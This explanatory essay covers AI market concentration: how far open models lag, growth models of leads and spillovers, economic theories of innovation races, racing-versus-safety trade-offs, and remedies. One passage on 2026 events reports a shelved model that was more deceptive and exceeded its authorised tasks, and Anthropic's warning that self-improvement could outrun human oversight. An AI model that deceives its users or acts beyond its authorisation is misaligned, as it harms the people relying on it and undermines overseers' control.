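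It isn't clear whether the lag is growing. AISI's range for cyber ability was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests open models' lag has shrunk. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap has widened since DeepSeek released R1. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

The smaller figures may be too low if they rely on public rather than private benchmarks. Developers can find the questions of a public benchmark and train on them, or adjust a model until its score improves. In August 2026 GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a public test of finding known security flaws, and beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Judged by that test alone, Z.ai was not behind. Epoch AI's October estimate, which combines several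 tests, puts the same model six to seven months behind.

Leading companies' advantage may be larger in everyday work than on any benchmark. Even private benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a computer can score, and developers train their models on similar tasks. Leading companies also have more customers to learn from. AISI found a lag of about four months on short cyber tasks and almost seven months on long simulated attacks, though it had fewer long tests. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber tasks when it was released, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

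Some errors make open models look worse than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where the models sometimes run badly. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private benchmark, which may have raised OpenAI's scores.

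All of these lags run from one public release to another. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American companies often spend months testing a model before releasing it, and that Chinese developers use the time to keep improving theirs. If a leader holds a model back for three months and a follower releases its own immediately, a measured lag of four months is really a lag of seven. Customers can't buy an unreleased model, so the shorter figure is the relevant one for prices. The longer figure is a better guide to who is ahead in research, because the leader's researchers can already use the model.

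## How a lead grows or shrinks, and how firms respond

A company with ten times a rival's compute may be only a few months ahead of it. Whether that lead grows to years depends on how much each discovery helps the company make the next one and how much of its research reaches its rivals.

### Two firms that learn nothing from each other

The larger firm has ten times the compute of the smaller one and enough staff to use it, so its research effort is ten times as large. The firms start with equally good technology and keep all their discoveries secret. Suppose that λ, the parallelisation penalty, is 0.5 and that β, idea difficulty, is 1. These values keep the sums simple and don't describe any real company. The idea production function then becomes

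dA/dt = δ × √R

If research effort stays constant, each firm's technology improves by a fixed amount every year, and the larger firm's yearly improvement is 3.16 (the square root of ten) times the smaller firm's. The common starting point matters less over time, so the larger firm's technology approaches 3.16 times the smaller firm's. It never exceeds that ratio because the firm that is ahead has to work on harder ideas.

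If AI systems do the research, better technology also lets each chip do more of it, so *R* becomes *K* × *A*. The larger firm's technology then settles at ten times the smaller firm's. With ten times the chips, each doing ten times as much research, its research effort is 100 times the smaller firm's. Its technology therefore improves by ten times as much each year (the square root of 100), which is just enough to stay ten times ahead.

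For other values, the long-run lead is the ratio of the firms' compute raised to the power λ/β if people do the research, or λ/(β − λ) if AI systems do. It takes a while to build up. The table shows the larger firm's technology as a multiple of the smaller firm's, if the smaller firm's technology starts at 1 and at first improves at a rate of 1 a year:

| Who does the research | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Long run |
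|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.16 |
| AI systems | 3.0 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 10 |

The larger firm can also train its models on ten times as many chips. Its effective compute is therefore about 32 times the smaller firm's in the long run if people do the research, and 100 times if AI systems do. Based on the exam scores that Mertens and colleagues analysed, if the smaller firm's model scored 50 per cent, the larger firm's would score about 77 per cent in the first case and 83 per cent in the second. Automating research triples the lead in technology but adds only about six points to the score.

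A head start matters much less without extra compute. If two firms have equal compute but one starts with technology twice as good, its lead shrinks to 9 per cent after ten years if people do the research, or 14 per cent if AI systems do.

### When the gap keeps growing

The lead settles because ideas get harder to find faster than better technology speeds up research. Once λ exceeds β, the reverse is true of automated research, and each firm's progress accelerates. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.5, and the smaller firm needs a year to double its technology for the first time. The larger firm needs only three months. In less than two years, the larger firm will have doubled its technology ten times and the smaller firm not quite twice. The lead will then be about 270-fold and still growing.

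Even when two firms have equal compute, a head start now produces a growing gap in quality. A firm that is a year ahead stays exactly a year ahead, but over a decade its technology goes from twice as good as its rival's to almost ten times as good.

Nobody has shown that λ exceeds β for AI research. A shortage of computing power for experiments, or Trammell's limit on parallel work, could also keep progress from accelerating indefinitely.

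### How spillovers shrink the gap

Now suppose that each firm benefits from a fifth of the other's research effort without paying for it. With the original values for λ and β, the long-run lead falls from 3.16 to 1.8 if people do the research, and from 10 to 2.0 if AI systems do. Spillovers shrink the lead more when research is automated because the leader produces so much of it. Once the lead settles at 2.0, the smaller firm gets four-fifths of its useful research from its rival.

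Spillovers can also stop a lead from growing indefinitely. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and a fifth of all research spills over, the lead settles at about six. This assumes the smaller firm can use the same share of the leader's research however far behind it falls, which may not be realistic. Some methods are useful only to a firm with a lot of compute, and a leader can become more secretive.

Copying can also be treated as a delay. If a follower gets all of the leader's discoveries six months late, the lead can never exceed six months of the leader's progress. That lead is a factor of 1.7 if the leader's technology improves threefold a year, and 3.2 if it improves tenfold a year. When AI speeds up a leader's research, followers therefore have to copy faster to stay equally close.

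### What could widen a lead

A company with a better model can earn more and buy more chips, which helps it build the next model. If each doubling of a firm's technology lets it buy 41 per cent more chips, the long-run lead in the example with automated research and no spillovers rises from 10 to 100. If each doubling paid for twice as many chips, the lead would grow without limit. Feedback loops from revenue and automated research can therefore produce a runaway lead together even if neither could alone.

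Anthropic's revenue rose more than eightfold in three quarters, and the company spent much of the money on compute. But revenue growth can slow quickly. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from almost 150 per cent to about 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz links to users' dislike of several Claude models and a strong competing model from OpenAI. Compute spending also depends less on current revenue because investors will fund a company they expect to succeed later. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion, several times its revenue so far.

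The leader could also use its best models in its own research. Korinek and Vipra call this an "intelligence feedback loop" and warn that it could leave competitors further and further behind, as long as progress doesn't get harder too quickly. When they wrote in 2024, Google had recently announced that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. Two years later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing over 90 per cent of its own code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

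These figures don't measure how much faster research has become. They also don't measure an advantage over competitors, because programmers at other companies can use Claude too. Internal models give their developer an advantage only to the extent that they are better than the models everyone else can buy. A developer can increase that advantage by keeping its best model to itself or selling it only to selected customers, which Epoch AI notes would also make distillation harder.

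Withholding a model from customers is expensive, though. Anthropic's sales bring in several times the cost of the computing power that serves its customers. When chips are scarce, a company that moves them from customers to automated researchers loses that revenue and some of the chips it could have bought with it, so it must choose to some extent between the two feedback loops.

Automated researchers could also reduce spillovers, because they won't leave to start a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk founded xAI. Both companies are among the four leading developers in Korinek and Vipra's 2024 ranking. A company that relies on AI for most of its research may have fewer people who know how everything works. If spillovers in the two-firm example fell from a fifth to a twentieth, the long-run lead with automated research would rise from 2.0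 to 3.6. Trammell points out that some growth models predict much faster technological progress when researchers can't leave to compete. Customers could therefore get better technology from fewer companies.

### What could close a lead

A newcomer with enough capital can buy chips and hire people who already know how to train large models. It doesn't need to repeat all of the leader's past research, because some of that research is already known outside the firm and some is obsolete.

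A change of method can make even more of that research obsolete. Goldstein and Salib observe that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, when it had just invented the Transformer and had plenty of money and computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic still got ahead of it. Korinek and Vipra note that the rapid rise of language models surprised both of the Google laboratories that later merged into Google DeepMind. A new method can also strengthen the leader if the leader finds it first or if the method needs a lot of computing power.

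xAI, which reached the top three on a popular leaderboard within 17 months of its founding, is the best example of entry with capital. Korinek and Vipra see this as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough can challenge the leaders. xAI had another advantage in its close relationship with the social network X, which supplied training data. Epoch AI thinks that its next two models, Grok 3 and Grok 4, were probably inefficient for the compute they used. If so, xAI may have made up for a lack of know-how by buying more chips.

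xAI reached the front of the field quickly but did not stay there. At the end of 2025 it had the least compute of the five largest developers, and it has since rented computing power to two of its rivals.

Meta had a large stock of chips, an experienced research laboratory and a very profitable advertising business, but it came late to language models. Its first Llama model, released in February 2023, was clearly behind the best models. Korinek and Vipra argue that Meta could matter in the market only by giving the model away. By November 2024 its best model was in the top ten, though people would still have preferred OpenAI's about 60 per cent of the time. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning the largest version of Llama 4 in favour of a closed model, and in 2025 it spent heavily to hire researchers from competitors.

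The two cases suggest that money can buy a place near the front, but owning many chips isn't enough. The contrast between them is weak, however, because xAI's model would have beaten Meta's in only about 53 per cent of comparisons on the same leaderboard. Meta also used many of its chips to select posts and advertisements, and it had less to gain from selling a chatbot than a company with no other business. Its difficulties may therefore reflect how it used its chips and how much it wanted to win, as well as a lack of know-how.

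### Whether leaders or challengers try harder

Whether a lead grows or shrinks also depends on whether the leader or a challenger is willing to spend more on the next improvement. Economists disagree about which one that is, and an example can show why. Suppose a leader's profit is $10 billion a year, and a better model would raise it to $12 billion. If a challenger developed that model first, the challenger would earn $6 billion and the leader's profit would fall to $4 billion.

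Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compared what a monopolist and a newcomer would each gain from an invention. In the example, the leader gains only $2 billion a year, because profits from the new model mostly replace profits the leader already earns. The challenger has no existing profits to replace and gains $6 billion, so it has more reason to invest.

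But Arrow's monopolist could do nothing and keep its existing profit. In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a leader that knows someone else will make the invention if it doesn't. The leader then earns $12 billion if it gets the invention and $4 billion if a challenger does, a difference of $8 billion. It will outbid the challenger, because a monopoly earns more than two competing companies combined.

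Jennifer Reinganum added uncertainty in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983). She assumed that firms that spend more are likely to make a discovery sooner, but that nobody knows when it will come. Suppose the new model is so good that whoever develops it takes the whole market and earns $12 billion. The leader still earns $10 billion a year while it waits, so it has less reason to hurry than a challenger that earns nothing. Reinganum found that for such large advances, the leader invests less than the challenger and is therefore more likely to lose its position.

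AI companies today resemble Gilbert and Newbery's leader more than Arrow's, because several rivals are close behind and an old model soon loses its value whatever its owner does. OpenAI's behaviour in 2024 fits this. According to Korinek and Vipra, it repeatedly released an update shortly after another company's model topped the leaderboard. When it raised money that October, it also insisted that its new investors not fund its rivals, which could make the rivals' research harder.

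Reinganum's argument would matter more if one company pulled far ahead, because the leader might then slow down and a challenger might gamble on a new method. Goldstein and Salib draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt to argue that innovation is fastest when competition is moderate, so that firms have to keep working but have enough market power to profit from the results. Goldstein and Salib think AI may already be close to that point. All these theories concern how much firms invest, and more investment in AI may not always be good.

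### Racing and safety

Companies that are afraid of losing a race may spend less time making their models safe. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman made this argument mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI system. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system will avoid a disaster if it wins. Safety takes effort away from speed, so the team with the highest score wins:

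score = capability − safety

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team dislikes a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.3. The follower will do so if that gamble is worth more to it than letting the leader win, which is the case when

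s − 0.3 > (1 − e) × s

This simplifies to *s* > 0.3/*e*. To keep the follower from gambling, the leader has to lower its own safety to 0.3/*e*, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster if *e* is 1 and a 40 per cent chance if *e* is 0.5. Doubling the lead to 0.6 has the same effect as halving the enmity, so in this model a company that is further ahead can be more careful without prompting the follower to gamble.

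Armstrong and colleagues found that adding more teams can also increase the danger. Giving teams more information about one another's capabilities can increase it too, since a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to gamble. This counts against publishing detailed comparisons of competitors, although regulators and customers have good reasons to want them.

The model exaggerates the conflict between safety and success. It assumes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release several models a year and lose customers if a model misbehaves. Some safety work also makes a product better. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that competitors may rush products out and neglect safety research, while a dominant company may take more account of the harm its models could do. But they also warn that if most of the economy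 relied on that company's model, a single flaw could affect everyone at once, and the company might gain too much influence over its regulators.

### What the leading companies did in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A simple race model would not predict this decision. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

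OpenAI gave up a release in a close contest, so competition had not removed all concern for safety. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Few businesses want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI already had other models to sell. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The episode is good evidence that a company will hold back a product with visible faults, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if the fault endangered people other than its customers, or if waiting meant losing the lead.

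In June, Anthropic wanted AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". But Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October that automating research was the core of its business plan, that it expected to lose to rivals if it failed at this, and that it would not slow down alone.

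Anthropic told investors in the same document that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It then amended what the document said about how close it was to automating research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. In an amendment in early November, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a second amendment, on 10 November, that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold.

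In the early November amendment, Anthropic also warned about oversight. It admitted that it had failed to notice large increases in the speed of its research in the past and might again notice them only afterwards, according to a translation in IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). It added that capabilities may improve faster than it can develop and test safeguards. Anthropic said it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human supervision, and that it was considering changing its safety policy to keep people in control.

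The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against self-improving AI, accuses Anthropic of warning the public about a danger while promoting it to investors as an advantage. It also points out that the company dropped an earlier promise to pause unsafe development. Motives are hard to judge from a prospectus, because companies list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits and describe opportunities in order to sell shares. But the combination of statements is what one would expect from Armstrong and colleagues' model, since a company may sincerely prefer that everyone slow down and still refuse to do so alone.

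Pressure from shareholders probably doesn't explain the refusal. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. An independent trust can choose most of Anthropic's directors, and a company set up by the co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Anthropic's leaders therefore have unusual freedom to accept lower profits, but they can't make OpenAI or Google slow down too.

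### Remedies for concentration

Korinek and Vipra propose measures aimed at each source of a lead. Shared data sets would help companies with few users, and common technical standards would make it easier for customers to switch. Governments could weaken the feedback from internal models by requiring leading firms to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their most capable tools. In the two-firm example with automated research, raising spillovers from a fifth to a half would reduce the long-run lead from 2.0 to 1.3.

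The example leaves out the fact that a leader that had to give away half of its results would have less reason to pay for research. Sharing could also spread dangerous abilities, and Korinek and Vipra accept that society may have to give up some competition if models become dangerous enough.

They also want authorities to watch deals that work like mergers but aren't called mergers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Blocking such deals would keep more companies independent only if those companies could afford to continue. Korinek and Vipra suspect that rising development costs helped push Inflection and two similar companies into their deals.

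In a 2023 paper, written while GPT-4 was far ahead, Vipra and Korinek suggested that governments might regulate the most advanced models much like electricity or water. Regulators would ensure reasonable prices and equal access, and set standards for safety, privacy and reliability. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among models behind the frontier and saw less need for competition policy there.

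Price regulation would be especially difficult because regulators usually let a utility charge enough to recover its approved costs, so an AI regulator would have to decide how much research was worth paying for. Goldstein and Salib argue that nobody can make that judgement well, because even leading experts disagree about which methods will work. They prefer to let several companies make large bets, most of which will fail. Their objection applies less to safety standards, since a regulator can require a test without choosing the research programme.

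Goldstein and Salib recommend doing nothing about market power for now. They argue that unusually high profits would reward the leaders for improving their models, and that followers would soon compete those profits away. They doubt that a state-funded developer would help, because it would have to bid for the same scarce engineers and chips, but they make an exception for a public project with a goal that private companies are unlikely to pursue. They also support regulating other dangers from AI, which they treat as separate from monopoly.

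Their case for waiting is strong while followers stay a few months behind. It weakens if automated research makes leads grow or reduces spillovers, because a government that waits for proof of a runaway lead may be too late to reverse it. If Anthropic can miss an acceleration in its own laboratory, a competition authority that sees only released models will probably notice even later. Under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, for example, a company normally has to meet the law's criteria for three years before regulators can apply its rules for dominant platforms, and by then the leading companies may have changed several times.

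Governments could collect better information without regulating prices. They could ask developers how much compute they use for research, how far their internal models are ahead of their released ones, and how much work AI does in building the next model. Regulators could keep the answers confidential so that competitors don't learn exactly how far behind they are.

Safety rules that apply to every developer could also reduce the pressure to race. In the earlier example with two teams, suppose a regulator forbids either team to choose a safety level below 0.5. The follower can then no longer catch up by cutting safety below that level, so the leader, which is 0.3 ahead, can choose almost 0.8, more than the rule requires, without any risk of being overtaken. Without the rule, and with an enmity of 1, the leader could choose only 0.3.

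This works only if the regulator can check what each company does and the rule covers all the serious competitors. Korinek and Vipra note that Google and Anthropic both delayed the European release of early models, so strict rules in one place may just lead companies to launch elsewhere. A voluntary agreement to slow down would also require a way to check compliance, and it might break competition law unless governments approved it.
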